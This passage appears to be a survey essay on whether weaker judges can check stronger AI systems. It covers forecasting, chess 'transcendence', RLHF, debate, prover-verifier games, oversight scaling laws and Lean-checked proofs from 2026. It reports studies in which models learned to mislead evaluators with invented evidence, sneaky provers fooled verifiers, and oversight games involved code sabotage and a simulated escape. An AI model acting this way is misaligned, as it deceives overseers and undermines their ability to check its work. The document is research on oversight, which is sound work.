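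It is less clear how well AI answers conditional questions, such as how a new policy would change the crime rate. Around 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute found that AI systems did significantly worse on these than on ordinary questions. When the blog Astral Codex Ten discussed conditional questions in 2026, the experts it consulted thought the systems were still worse than top superforecasters.

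### Right answers without usable reasons

People can properly check a forecast only against the outcome, though they can look earlier for contradictions between a system's forecasts. *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* describes asking a forecasting system whether the rate of respiratory infections in the United States would halve by 2040. After five minutes it gave a probability of 7%. Suppose another forecaster says 20%, and in 2040 the rate hasn't halved. The system gave that outcome a probability of 93% and the other forecaster gave it 80%, so the evidence favours the system by only 1.16 to 1.

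A record of many predictions is more informative, but it has to be very long to show clearly which forecaster is better. Suppose each event in a series has a 70% chance of happening, and one forecaster always says 70% while another always says 60%. On average, it takes over 200 events before the evidence favours the better forecaster by 100 to 1.

The system gave four reasons for its 7% estimate: more than 200 viruses cause colds, the project to end them had a tight schedule, few people might use the treatments, and the country lacks good data on how many people catch colds. A reader can check each reason and may find them persuasive, but they explain only why the probability is low, not why it is 7% rather than 3% or 15%.

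On BrainBench, the models gave no reasons. A laboratory could learn from the two perplexities that a drug probably reduces activity in some brain region, but not how it does so or whether a larger dose would have the same effect. Luo and colleagues suspect that prediction in neuroscience depends on many noisy, intertwined signals, in which case asking a model to reason step by step wouldn't help. If so, there might be no short explanation to find. They write that "Prediction is very important, but not everything," and so they expect human experts to keep providing the scientific explanations.

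Reasons can also make a wrong prediction look convincing. In *Science Prediction Universe*, agents often supported their rankings with chemical or physical simulations. Tu and colleagues read some of the runs that went wrong and found that the agents had typically calculated something that was easy to compute but didn't determine the outcome. A reader could have repeated such a simulation, got the same numbers and still had the wrong ranking.

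## Models that outperform the people they learned from

Tests like BrainBench can't show whether a model has surpassed the people who wrote its training text, because nobody knows exactly what was in that text or how able those people were. Researchers can avoid this problem by training small models on data from sources they have chosen. In *An AI Which Imitates Humans Can Beat Humans*, Cunningham (2023) asked whether an AI that learns to predict what people would do can outperform them, and said he had found little discussion of the question. Since then, researchers have tested this by training models on data from chess players and simulated experts.

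### Learning chess from weak players

In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained language models on records of chess games. They call it "transcendence" when a model that learned only to imitate a group of experts outperforms the best of them.

The games came from Lichess, a free chess website where every player has a rating and the average is around 1500. The full collection had about a billion games, which the researchers filtered by player rating. One model trained only on games between players rated up to 1000, another up to 1300 and a third up to 1500. Each model had 50 million parameters and learned to predict the next character in records such as "1.e4 e5 2.Nf3 Nc6". Their training data did not include images of the board, the rules of chess or the players' ratings.

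The researchers measured the models' strength by having them play the chess program Stockfish. To get reliable ratings for Stockfish, they first had it play several hundred games on Lichess at three difficulty levels, which were rated 1552, 1842 and 2142. Each model then played 100 games against each level and lost any game in which it failed to produce a legal move in five attempts.

The models with caps of 1000 and 1300 both reached a rating of about 1500, well above any player in their training data. By the usual rating formula, a player rated 1500 should score about 95% of the points against a player rated 1000. The model with a cap of 1500 didn't surpass the players it learned from.

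In a blog post about the study, Zhang and Malach (2024) say their main inspiration was Maia 1, an earlier and different kind of network that learned from players rated between 1100 and 1200 and plays at about 1500.

### The theorem on temperature

The two successful models beat the players they learned from only when the program that ran them favoured the most likely moves. A setting called temperature controls this. The program raises each of the model's probabilities to the power of 1/temperature, then rescales them to add up to 1. A temperature of 1 leaves the probabilities unchanged, while a temperature of 0.5 turns 70%, 20% and 10% into about 91%, 7% and 2%. The models reached a rating of 1500 at a temperature of 0.001, where the program almost always picks the most likely move.

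Zhang and colleagues prove that in a simple setting, a low temperature is necessary. Suppose k experts answer questions, and each expert is equally likely to have answered any given question. A perfect imitator gives each answer the average of the probabilities that the experts give it. If R is the average quality of someone's answers, then

R(imitator) = [R(expert 1) + … + R(expert k)] / k ≤ R(best expert)

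At a temperature of 1, the imitator's expected score is an average of the experts' scores, so it never beats the best expert. There is also a proof that it beats every expert at all sufficiently low temperatures if, and only if, always choosing the most likely answer would do so.

For example, suppose each player finds the right move 70% of the time and their errors scatter over several other moves. A model that copies how often they choose each move is also right 70% of the time, while a model that always plays the most likely move is always right. Zhang and Malach compare the second model to a beginner who plays whichever move most of the weak players in an auditorium shout out.

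A model that imitates a group of experts can find the right answer even when most of them don't know it. Suppose four experts each know a different quarter of a subject and guess at random among ten possible answers on everything else. Each expert is right 32.5% of the time. Averaged over the four experts, the probability on any question is 32.5% for the right answer and 7.5% for each wrong one, so a model that learns these averages and picks the most likely answer is always right.

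Voting fails when people make the same mistake. If 60% of players choose the same bad move in some position and the other 40% find the right one, an imitator that takes the most likely move will choose the bad one. Suppose one position in ten is like this, and in the other nine, as in the first example, 70% of players find the right move. A typical player is then right 67% of the time overall and the imitator 90%, but the imitator is always wrong in positions that two players in five get right. The model's probabilities wouldn't show which positions these are, because a shared mistake with a probability of 60% looks much like a right move with a probability of 70%.

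Lowering the temperature makes the model a worse predictor of the players. In the first example, the model would give almost no probability to the 30% of moves that are errors, so its log loss on those moves would be very high. The model's success at chess therefore came from changing how the program used its predictions, without improving them.

### What limited the chess models

The researchers used Stockfish to estimate how much each move changed the chance of winning. For the model with a cap of 1000, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.001 raised the estimated chance by an average of 2.15 percentage points. Most of the gain came from a few positions, and in some of them it was over 5 points. This fits the voting explanation, because weak players often play reasonably well until they make a serious blunder, and different players blunder in different places.

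Zhang and colleagues think the model with a cap of 1500 failed because its data was less varied. In positions that appeared more than 100 times, players' moves varied most in the data with a cap of 1000 and least in the data with a cap of 1500. They suggest that a player rated 1000 plays like one rated 1500 who makes random errors, but that the same isn't true of players rated 1500 and 2000. If most players rated 1500 miss the same tactic, a vote among them won't correct the mistake.

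This explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it comes from three sets of games and from positions mostly in openings and endgames. The models with caps of 1000 and 1300 both stopped at about 1500, so the limit might be partly due to the small size of the networks, which had to keep track of the board from a string of characters. Training larger models on the same games would help separate the two explanations.

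The researchers also tried lower temperatures with language models of up to 7 billion parameters on reading-comprehension questions, and the answers improved. But they didn't compare these models with the people who wrote the training text, so the result shows only that temperature matters outside chess.

### Denoising, selection and generalization

Unlike chess players, who all play the same game, most authors write about some subjects more than others. *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes three ways a model could outperform a varied group of authors, and tests each in an invented world.

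This world has about 25,000 people, places and other entities, and 54,500 facts about them, such as "The place of death of Glimmerhold is Galadron Abyss." The names are made up, so a model can't have learned the facts beforehand. The researchers created simulated experts, gave each one a partly wrong version of the facts, and generated paragraphs from what each expert believed. They then trained existing small language models on these paragraphs and tested whether the models could complete sentences about the world with the true facts.

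The effect in the chess experiment is called *skill denoising*. In another test of it, each expert knew a random 20% of the facts and made independent errors on the rest. A model trained on 100 such experts completed over 80% of the facts correctly, because on a typical question about 20 experts agree on the right answer while the others' wrong answers differ. When the model sampled at a temperature of 1, its accuracy stayed close to a single expert's.

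*Skill selection* can work even when most people share a misconception, as long as the people who know better write more about the subject. Suppose 90 laypeople share the same wrong belief about a point of law, and ten lawyers are right. If everyone writes about it once, the wrong answer appears 90 times and the right one ten times. If each lawyer instead writes about it 20 times, the right answer appears 200 times, still against 90 for the wrong one. In the experiment, each expert knew only 1% or 10% of the facts, but the model's accuracy was nearly perfect when there were enough experts and they wrote mostly about their own areas.

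For two experts a and b, Abreu and colleagues prove that a faithful imitator can beat both only if

average of (r_a − r_b) × (g_a − g_b) > 0

Here r_a is the quality of expert a's answer to a question, g_a is the probability that a text about that question came from expert a, and the average is over the questions in the test. Roughly, each expert must tend to write more about the questions they answer better than the other expert does. If each expert knows the answers to a different half of the questions and writes only about that half, a model that imitates them faithfully answers every question correctly at a temperature of 1. The chess theorem doesn't rule this out, because it assumes that every expert is equally likely to have answered each question.

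It isn't clear how often real text meets this condition. Doctors probably write more about rare diseases than other people do, but someone who thinks the moon landings were faked may write about them far more than a historian does.

*Skill generalization* means answering a question that no expert could answer alone. One expert might know that Glimmerhold died in Galadron Abyss, and another that Morrathis Voidstrider governs Galadron Abyss. To say who governs the place where Glimmerhold died, the model has to combine the two facts. The training text included 80,000 such combined facts, each with both parts known to a single expert. The test used pairs of facts where no single expert knew both.

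This was much harder than denoising or selection. A model with a billion parameters completed nearly all the single facts correctly but only 34% of the combined ones. Always picking the entity that appears most often with the second relation would score 20%. Describing the single facts in more varied language raised the model's score to 37%, and preliminary tests suggested that larger models would help only a little. A model trained to write the intermediate entity before its answer scored over 60%.

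Abreu and colleagues offer a theory of when a model should learn to combine facts. A model that memorizes combined facts has to store each one, while a model that combines single facts has to store only those and a method of combining them, which takes a fixed amount of space. If training finds the simplest model that fits the data, the model should learn to combine once the combined facts in the training text outnumber the single facts by enough to offset that space. In the experiment there were 80,000 combined facts and 54,500 single ones, yet the model got most of the test questions wrong. Either the method takes a lot of space or training doesn't reliably find the simplest model.

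### Errors that follow a rule

*Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (Krestnikov, 2026) compares the effects of scattered and shared errors in contradictory training text. Krestnikov trained small models from scratch on 5,000 mathematics problems, each shown once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. In one version of the data the errors were random, and in another they followed a consistent false rule for each type of problem.

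He compared the probability of the correct solution with the total probability of all the wrong solutions his program could have generated. A model that faithfully imitated its training data would give the correct solution a 50% share. When the errors were random, a model with 86 million parameters gave it 59%, while smaller models did not favor it. When the errors followed a consistent false rule, the same 86-million-parameter model gave it 49%, and he attributes the small shortfall to the wrong solutions being slightly shorter. In tests on similar data, models with up to 3 billion parameters gave it about 55% to 57% with random errors and 50% with the consistent rule.

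Real models can therefore favour the truth slightly more than a perfect imitator would, at least when they can't predict the errors. The effect on the answers they choose can be larger. When the 86-million-parameter models always chose the most likely next token, those trained with random errors solved 53% of test problems, and those trained with the false rule solved 36%.

The model also preferred the false solution to the correct one in 72% of cases when 60% of the training solutions followed the false rule, and in 90% of cases when 80% did. Results were similar with real text. When half the Wikipedia paragraphs in the training data had their names consistently replaced, for example with every "France" changed to "Japan", the models showed no preference for the true versions.

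This is a preprint by a single author, and Krestnikov makes no claims about commercial models. Models did slightly prefer the truth to one other consistent false rule, and he can't explain why. He had also suspected that models prefer the truth because it takes less information to describe, as the paper's title suggests, but the two experiments he designed to show this measured something else.

### Whether people could check the answers

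If an answer comes from denoising or selection, somebody in the training data already gave it. To check it, a person can look for someone who knows the subject and ask for the reasons. Counting many people's answers wouldn't be enough, because that repeats the vote, including any mistake most people share. In chess, a better check is to work out what happens after the move.

Denoising can still produce long pieces of work that almost nobody could have produced alone. Suppose a calculation has 100 steps and a competent person gets each one right 95% of the time. Only about 0.6% of such people would finish without an error. If different people make different errors, a model that always takes the most likely step would get the whole calculation right. People could check the result because each step is ordinary, and they could divide up the steps if there were too many for one person.

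Generalization could lead to conclusions that are harder to check, since nobody in the data knew the answer. But in the experiment by Abreu and colleagues, two experts could have found each answer by talking to each other. If the model writes that Glimmerhold died in Galadron Abyss and that Morrathis Voidstrider governs Galadron Abyss, each expert can confirm one of those facts. Writing down the intermediate step therefore made the answers easier to check as well as more accurate. The experiment never combined more than two facts, though, and a conclusion that combined thousands of facts from dozens of fields would be much harder for people to check.

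Zhang and colleagues say that their chess results offer no evidence that a model can find new solutions beyond the reach of a human expert. The newsletter Programmable Mutter, in *When AIs outperform the experts that train them, is that AGI?*, goes further and treats the study as a start towards seeing such models as tools that extract varied human knowledge and make it more useful, rather than as reasoners. That description seems to fit denoising and selection well, but whether it would fit a model that was good at generalization is less clear. Abreu and colleagues also note that their three modes leave out skill discovery.

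These experiments therefore don't test the argument that the training objective doesn't limit models to human ability. The chess models surpassed players rated 1000 and 1300, but many people are rated above 1500. A vote among writers who have no proof of Goldbach's conjecture also wouldn't produce one. To find a proof, a model would need to combine existing mathematics in a new way or discover a new method. A test with 54,500 invented facts is little evidence of how well a model trained on trillions of tokens could do that.

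Historical text might allow a more realistic test. *Time Machine Experiments* (2026) describes Talkie, a 13-billion-parameter language model trained on 260 billion tokens of English text published before 1930. Researchers could ask it to prove a later result that they already know how to check, such as Gödel's incompleteness theorem, which appeared in 1931. Asking a modern model to pretend that it is 1929 wouldn't work as well, because the instruction doesn't reliably remove what the model learned from later text. Talkie's developers avoided using modern text-recognition models to digitize old documents, because these can insert present-day facts. A correct proof would be strong evidence that a model can go beyond everyone it learned from, but a failure would show much less, since a larger model trained on more text might still succeed.

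## People judging answers from stronger models

Logicians could easily judge a proof of Gödel's theorem by Talkie, because they already understand the theorem. A judge has more trouble with an answer from a model that knows more about the question. The judge may approve the answer because it is right, or only because the model argues well. Researchers have tested this by having a weaker judge, either a person or a less capable model, evaluate a stronger model's answers.

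### Training on approval

Developers often train models with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which rewards answers that people are likely to approve of. In the Goldbach example, rewards from readers left convincing false proofs far more common than real ones. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether something similar happens with real evaluators.

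In the first task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a passage and argued for its choice. Thirty-five people, mostly teachers, writers, editors and college students, had three minutes to decide which answer was right. They could look at the passage, but it averaged about 5,000 tokens, which would take most people about 15 minutes to read. In the second task, a model wrote a program to solve a hard coding problem. Ten engineering and computer science students had ten minutes to decide whether the program was correct, and they could run it on their own test cases.

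The evaluators judged 250 questions per task, with answers from before and after the training, and didn't know which version had written an answer.

| Task and source of the reward | Evaluators' error rate, before → after | Wrong answers they approved, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Passages; people's judgments of similar arguments | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Passages; votes from a public chatbot-comparison site | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
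| Programs; two simple tests | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Approval rose by 6 to 14 percentage points, while the share of correct answers barely changed. In the first row, the evaluators ended up doing worse than a coin toss. They used the full three minutes on the passages and spent slightly longer on the programs after the training than before it, so they weren't being lazy.

Nobody had told the models to mislead anyone. Before the training, a model might set out to defend answer A and end up arguing for answer B, or invent evidence that had nothing to do with the question. Afterwards, its arguments were more consistent and its invented evidence, such as statistics, was more believable. Its programs became harder to read, so evaluators relied on a few test cases instead of following the logic. In one example, the trained model's program passed 27% of the benchmark's tests, compared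 with 58% for the earlier model's program. But the trained model's program passed every test that the evaluators wrote, while the mistake in the earlier model's program was easy to find.

The models were small, at about 7 billion parameters, and the time limits were strict. The programming reward was a stand-in for human approval. A program earned it by passing the two simplest tests in the benchmark, whose results matched the evaluators' judgments almost as closely as the evaluators matched one another. When Wen and colleagues rewarded the models for being correct instead, the models got more answers right, and their wrong answers misled people far less often. So the problem seems to come from rewarding a flawed judgment, not from reinforcement learning in general.

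### Persuasion by the number of claims

Current models are also much more persuasive than those. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compares several current models with people who persuade professionally or competitively. The researchers, from the UK AI Security Institute, the University of Oxford and elsewhere, ran four experiments with a total of 6,923 people as the targets of persuasion.

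In the first three, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI or a human persuader for about 14 minutes, and rated it again. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who had chosen the issues and done about eight hours of paid research. The AI still moved people's ratings 4.6 points further than the debaters did. It beat professional canvassers by 5.9 points and members of the public by 8.2.

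In the fourth experiment, people could give any part of a real £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with people who had an unrelated conversation, those who talked to professional canvassers gave about 7 pence more, and those who talked to an AI gave about 21 pence more.

The AI's advantage probably came from how much it could write. It replied almost instantly with messages of about 294 words, whereas the debaters took 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers made the AI write at human speed and length, it did no better than debaters who had practised against it. These limits also cut the number of factual claims it made in a conversation from about 37 to 12. Across the groups of persuaders, the total number of claims was a better predictor of how far people changed their minds than the number of accurate claims. The share of a persuader's claims that were false had almost no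 correlation (0.05) with whether people thought the persuader had lied or made things up.

This weakens approval as evidence that an answer is right. Suppose half the programs a model writes are correct and evaluators approve 90% of the correct ones. If they also approve 30% of the wrong ones, roughly the rate before the training in Wen's experiment, then 75% of approved programs are correct. If they approve 48% of the wrong ones, the rate after training, only 65% of approved programs are correct. At 70%, the highest rate in the table, the share is 56%, slightly better than the 50% expected from picking programs at random.

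The persuasion study used policy proposals, which have no answer key, so it didn't test factual questions directly. The AI's effect on opinions also faded, from 12.9 points to 1.9 after five to ten months, and by then the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. But this fading wouldn't help an evaluator who has to approve an answer right after reading it.

Talking to a model can also make people more accurate. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) reports an early experiment in which people answered questions with the help of an unreliable chatbot. They did substantially better than the chatbot alone or people without it. These people were using the model to find an answer, while the persuaders were arguing for one side with nobody to contradict them.

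### Debate in practice

Researchers have also tested debate with real models and judges. In debate, a second model gains from exposing the first one's errors. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) review the earlier results in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* and describe them as mixed.

In 2024, Khan and colleagues had strong models debate questions about a text that the weaker judge couldn't see. The debates helped the judge, and making the debaters more persuasive helped further. That year, Kenton and colleagues also tested debates without a hidden text. These didn't consistently beat letting the judge answer without a debate.

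It makes sense that a hidden text would help, because a debater can settle a dispute by quoting a passage, and the judge needs no special ability to understand it. But a model that is better than its judge at physics may have nothing as simple to quote.

Carro and colleagues ran their own experiment without a hidden text. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated little-known facts about science and technology. One question was whether US policy in the 1970s restricted an existing market for supersonic aircraft or only supported exploratory research. Each copy had three turns of up to 100 words. The judges, who weren't experts, each chose an answer before and after reading a debate. The researchers arranged for about half the judges to start with a false belief about the general topic.

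Debate raised the judges' accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%. Other judges instead questioned a single model that argued for one answer, right or wrong, and their accuracy showed no real change, going from 51.3% to 48.8%. Having a second model argue the other side therefore seems to help, though 57.6% isn't far above the 50% expected from guessing. Combining the weighted votes of several people worked better, raising accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%.

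Carro and colleagues also say the benefit carried over to related questions that the judges hadn't seen debated. Accuracy on those rose from 50.6% to 58.4%, but they report a p-value of 1.0, so chance could easily explain the rise.

Debate didn't reliably help when weaker models were the judges. With debate, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though the fall wasn't quite statistically significant. These judges could already answer most of the questions correctly, so debate had less room to improve their accuracy. Adding more judges didn't help either. When groups of similar model judges discussed a debate, judges in the minority who had the right answer often abandoned it, and they did so more often than minority judges with the wrong answer switched to the right one.

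Other recent studies use debate to train models, with the judge's verdict as the reward. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), the judge sees a problem, a proposed answer and a critic's argument about that answer. Carro and colleagues describe two differing results from 2026. Wells and colleagues found that training with a weaker model as judge improved mathematical reasoning but also taught the debaters to exploit the judge's mistakes. Kenton and colleagues found that debate led to less reward hacking than ordinary training on AI feedback did. In reward hacking, a model earns a high score without doing what the score was meant to measure.

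### Prover-verifier games

A stronger model could also learn to write answers that a weaker one can check. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) tried this at OpenAI with grade-school mathematics problems.

OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024) describes a model trained only to get the right final answer. The model became good at the problems, but its solutions grew longer as it solved each one in several ways. Later, the solutions became largely unintelligible even when the answer was right. The paper reports that people with limited time made nearly twice as many errors when checking these solutions as when checking those from less heavily trained models.

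The alternative was a game between a large model, the prover, and a small one, the verifier. In the main experiment, developers had used about a thousand times as much computation to train the prover as to train the verifier. Each round of the game has four steps:

1. The prover writes many solutions to each problem, and a program marks them by comparing the final answers with the known ones.
2. The verifier trains on an equal mix of right and wrong solutions and learns to give the right ones higher scores.
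3. The prover trains against this verifier, and its prompt gives it one of two roles. A *helpful* prover earns the most for right solutions that the verifier scores highly, and a *sneaky* prover earns the most for wrong solutions that the verifier scores highly.
4. The new solutions, including the sneaky ones, go into the training data for the next round's verifier. Tricks that worked in one round then tend to fail in the next.

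In one problem, Aliya is 3, Shawna is three times as old as Aliya, and Shawna's father is five times as old as Shawna, so he is 45. In the first round, the sneaky prover correctly worked out that Shawna is 9 but then wrote that 5 × 9 = 36. By the third round its arithmetic was right, so a reader who checked only the multiplication would find nothing wrong. But it had multiplied Aliya's age by five instead of three, which made Shawna 15 and her father 75.

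The game is designed to have two properties. The helpful prover should always give correct solutions that the verifier accepts, and no prover of the same kind should be able to make the verifier accept a wrong one. Kirchner and colleagues prove that, if a prover could be any function from problems to solutions, these properties hold exactly when the players reach an equilibrium in which the verifier commits to a strategy first, the prover gives its best response, and neither gains by changing. Training real networks may not reach this equilibrium.

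Kirchner and colleagues tested whether people could check the results by hiring 75 people and giving them 45 seconds per solution. Over the rounds of training, these people judged the helpful prover's solutions faster and more accurately. By the end, they judged these solutions as well as those from the model before this training, which were easy to check but more often wrong.

Training for legibility limited the gain in accuracy. OpenAI reports that the helpful prover improved about half as much as it would have if trained only for right answers. For instance, if training only for right answers raised a model's score from 50% to 70%, the game would raise it to about 60%. Kirchner and colleagues call this loss the *legibility tax*.

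There is less evidence on how well the sneaky prover fools people. In a pilot study, ten people judged its solutions less accurately as the rounds went on. But they saw the rounds in order over a month, so they may have been getting tired, and the researchers warn that the design was flawed.

The method also depends on the gap between the two models. With a verifier ten times smaller than the main one, training became unstable and produced weak provers whose solutions were hard to read. When the two models were the same size, the verifier didn't become harder to fool over the rounds, possibly because a prover can easily predict the mistakes of a model so similar. This suggests that the method works only within a range of gaps. The gap between models and people might fall outside that range if models become far more capable than people.

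Under one version of the reward, the helpful and sneaky provers developed different styles, so a verifier could tell them apart without learning what makes a solution right. The sneaky prover is useful for training the verifier only if its solutions look like the helpful prover's.

Kirchner and colleagues suggested that a separate model might avoid the legibility tax by turning hard-to-follow solutions into ones that are easy to check. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026) uses such a translator, which is instructed to rewrite another model's rough work as a clear solution with the same reasoning and answer. The first model can then be trained for correctness rather than clarity. A sneaky translator tries to write an equally clear solution with a wrong answer. However, a clear solution might leave out the reasoning that produced the answer. That matters less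 in mathematics, where a valid proof is enough however the model found it, than in a forecast or a medical diagnosis.

### Checking for contradictions

A judge can sometimes show that a model is wrong without knowing the right answer. In *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023) look for answers from the same model that can't all be correct.

For example, a model might give a 60% probability that a ceasefire will hold until June and, in another conversation, a 60% probability that it will break down before then. Exactly one of these will happen, so the two probabilities should add up to 100%. Let p be the best possible estimate that the ceasefire will hold. The two errors together are

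|0.6 − p| + |0.6 − (1 − p)| ≥ 0.2

So whatever p is, at least one answer is off by 10 percentage points or more. A judge can work this out before June, without knowing anything about the war.

Other rules work the same way. The probability that two events both happen can't be higher than the probability of either one. The world record for the 100 metres can only get faster, so a forecast of 9.50 seconds for 2030 contradicts a forecast of 9.55 seconds for 2035. Fluri and colleagues found that GPT-4's forecasts of sports records broke this rule. They also found that an AI judge granted a defendant bail only after they added a felony to his criminal record.

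They also found that a chess engine gave opposing evaluations of boards that were equivalent under the rules. This is encouraging for people who have to check superhuman systems, because a person who would lose every game to the engine can still see that one of its evaluations must be wrong.

But a contradiction doesn't show which answer is wrong, and passing the checks is weak evidence of being right. A forecaster who gives a ceasefire a 90% chance of holding and a 10% chance of collapsing is consistent, even if the true chances are the other way round. Krestnikov's small models learned a consistent false rule as readily as the true one. If developers rewarded a model for passing the checks, it might learn only to make its answers agree with one another.

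### As the gap between judge and model grows

Most of these experiments use one or two gaps in ability between judge and model. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) tried to measure how oversight changes as the gap widens. They used four games played only by AI models. In each game, a "Guard" tried to catch or correctly judge an opponent called "Houdini".

They measured ability with Elo ratings, the system that chess uses. If the Guard's rating in a game is G and Houdini's is H, the Guard's chance of winning is

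1 / (1 + 10^((H − G)/400))

With equal ratings this is 50%. If the Guard is 400 points lower, it is about 9%.

Each model had a general rating from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare chatbots' answers, and a separate rating for each of the two roles in each game. Engels and colleagues fitted lines showing how skill in each role changed with general ability. In the game about finding sabotage in computer code, Houdini's rating rose much faster than the Guard's, which means that oversight gets worse as both become more capable. In debate, the judge's rating usually rose with general ability while the debaters' stayed flat, which is more hopeful.

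They also considered doing oversight in stages. A trusted model could supervise a slightly stronger one, which would then supervise one stronger still. Smaller gaps make each stage easier, but every stage has to succeed. Two stages that each work 80% of the time, for example, work together only 64% of the time. For a general gap of 400 points, with the best number of stages for each game, they estimated these chances of success:

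| Game | Estimated success of oversight |
|---|---|
| Debate | 51.7% |
| Mafia, a party game about finding a hidden enemy | 13.5% |
| Finding sabotage in code | 10.0% |
| A simulated attempt by an AI to escape control | 9.4% |

The figure for debate is the least impressive of the four, because a judge picking a side at random would succeed 50% of the time, while random play almost never wins the other games. The estimates generally fell further as the gap grew.

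The researchers calculated these figures from the fitted lines and did not run a full chain of overseers. The models were playing roles assigned by a prompt, and a model pretending to escape in a story may behave very differently from one that is trying to escape. The researchers measured general ability with Chatbot Arena ratings, which come from people's preferences between answers. Wen and colleagues had trained a model on such preferences and found that it became more convincing without becoming more accurate. Part of an apparent gap in ability could therefore be a gap in how much people like the answers.

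### Tests with known answers

To report how often judges are right, researchers need to know the right answers themselves. Wen and colleagues had the verdicts of readers who had no time limit, Kirchner and colleagues had the answers to the school problems, and Carro and colleagues wrote the true and false statements for their debates. They then made the judges weaker than the model by limiting the judges' time or choosing people without expertise. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), the judges were weaker because they assessed claims about COVID-19 without seeing the scientific articles that the models could cite.

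A person with three minutes to judge an answer could do better with an hour, and a layperson could ask an expert. But more time and expert help would not be enough if the answer depended on ideas that nobody has yet. The tests may also be too easy for the model that defends the truth, because it can draw on explanations that people have already written. A model that had discovered something new would have to invent the explanation as well.

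In other ways, the tests may be too hard on the judges. Someone deciding whether to rely on an important result could spend months checking it, consult specialists and use other software. The error rates from three-minute or 45-second tests don't show how such an investigation would turn out.

Without an answer key, researchers would also find it difficult to notice that a method had stopped working. Carro and colleagues could tell that debate had helped people and had probably made Claude Sonnet 4 a worse judge, because they could check the verdicts against known answers. On an open question, they would have seen only that some judges had changed their verdicts.

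Researchers could get closer to the real problem by having judges assess predictions about experiments that nobody has run yet, then scoring their verdicts once the results are in. But this works only for questions that an observation will eventually settle. For other questions, developers would have to rely on habits that models learned on questions with known answers. Kirchner and colleagues hope that legibility would carry over to such questions if the training covered many different subjects, but they trained on only one set of school problems and didn't test this.

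## The machine-written proofs of 2026

A program can check a formal proof that solves an open problem in mathematics, even though there is no known answer to compare it with. In 2026 OpenAI's models produced hundreds of claimed solutions to open problems, many with formal versions. Mathematicians then had to work out how much they could learn from the results and what the checking programs had confirmed.

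### What Lean checks

The formal versions are in Lean, a programming language that Leonardo de Moura began developing at Microsoft in 2013. According to the blog post *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026), he built it to prove that computer code was correct. Mathematicians adopted it later. Lean treats a mathematical statement as a specification and a proof as a program that meets it.

A number is even if it is twice some whole number, so a proof that the sum of two even numbers is even must take any two numbers 2j and 2k and give a whole number whose double is 2j + 2k. The proof gives j + k, along with a reason why 2(j + k) = 2j + 2k. Lean's kernel, the small program that checks proofs, confirms that the reason applies and accepts the proof. If the proof gave j + k + 1 instead, the kernel would reject it, because there is no valid reason why 2(j + k + 1) would equal 2j + 2k.

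The kernel checks a million lines the same way it checks these few. Someone who trusts it can skip the proof and read only the theorem's statement and the definitions behind it. As Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* explains, people must still check that the Lean statement is equivalent to the one mathematicians set out to prove.

It is easy to misstate a theorem in Lean. For example, 3 − 5 equals 0 if both are natural numbers, because the answer has to be a natural number too. Someone who forgets this can state a different theorem from the one they meant. Definitions can also be wrong. If a definition of "smooth flow" contains two contradictory conditions, no smooth flow exists, so Lean will accept a proof that every smooth flow lasts forever and also a proof that every smooth flow breaks down.

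A formal proof can also leave out the link to its subject. *The Positive Defect Problem* (2026) is about the equations of fluid motion, and Lean has checked every implication in it. But the Lean theorems are about sequences and functions of time, and the paper states that the fluid equations enter only through assumptions.

Vaishnavi Sundararajan, a computer scientist in Delhi, told The Indian Express that a bug in Lean's kernel could let invalid reasoning through. A commenter on *Navier-Stokes and Lean* had heard that such bugs are rare and show up only when someone deliberately exploits them, and thought a wrongly coded statement was the likelier problem. Another thought an unsupervised swarm of AI agents might exploit a bug. Running the proof through a second, independently written checker would make a bug harder to exploit, but it wouldn't catch a wrongly coded statement.

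Four releases by OpenAI came with very different amounts of checking:

| Release in 2026 | Written argument | Checks |
|---|---|---|
| Unit distances, 20 May | A few pages, after experts rewrote it | Experts followed every step |
| Navier–Stokes, 8 September | 166 pages | Lean accepted a proof that differs from the written one in places |
| 722 manuscripts, 6 October | 372 families of results | Formal proofs of 300 main results by mid-October |
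| Yang–Mills, 26 October | 1,147 pages | Lean accepted about a million lines; five physicists compared them with the claim |

### The unit-distance proof

In 1946 Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly 1 apart. A row of points spaced 1 apart gives n − 1 pairs, and a square grid gives almost 2n. Erdős improved on this by using a longer distance within the grid. Away from the edges, every grid point has 12 others at a distance of 5, because 25 equals both 5² + 0² and 3² + 4². Shrinking the grid to a fifth of its size turns these distances into 1 and gives about 6n pairs. Some other distances give more, but the number of pairs per point still grows more slowly than any fixed positive power of n. Erdős conjectured that this is true of every arrangement.

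OpenAI's model disproved the conjecture. It showed that for some fixed ε greater than zero, there are arbitrarily large arrangements with

number of pairs ≥ n^(1+ε)

Alon, Bloom and colleagues (2026), in *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture*, give a complete proof in a few pages. In outline, it works like this:

1. Erdős's grid consists of the numbers a + bi, where a and b are whole. The proof replaces them with richer number systems, in which every number has f complex coordinates. These numbers form a grid in a space with f complex dimensions.
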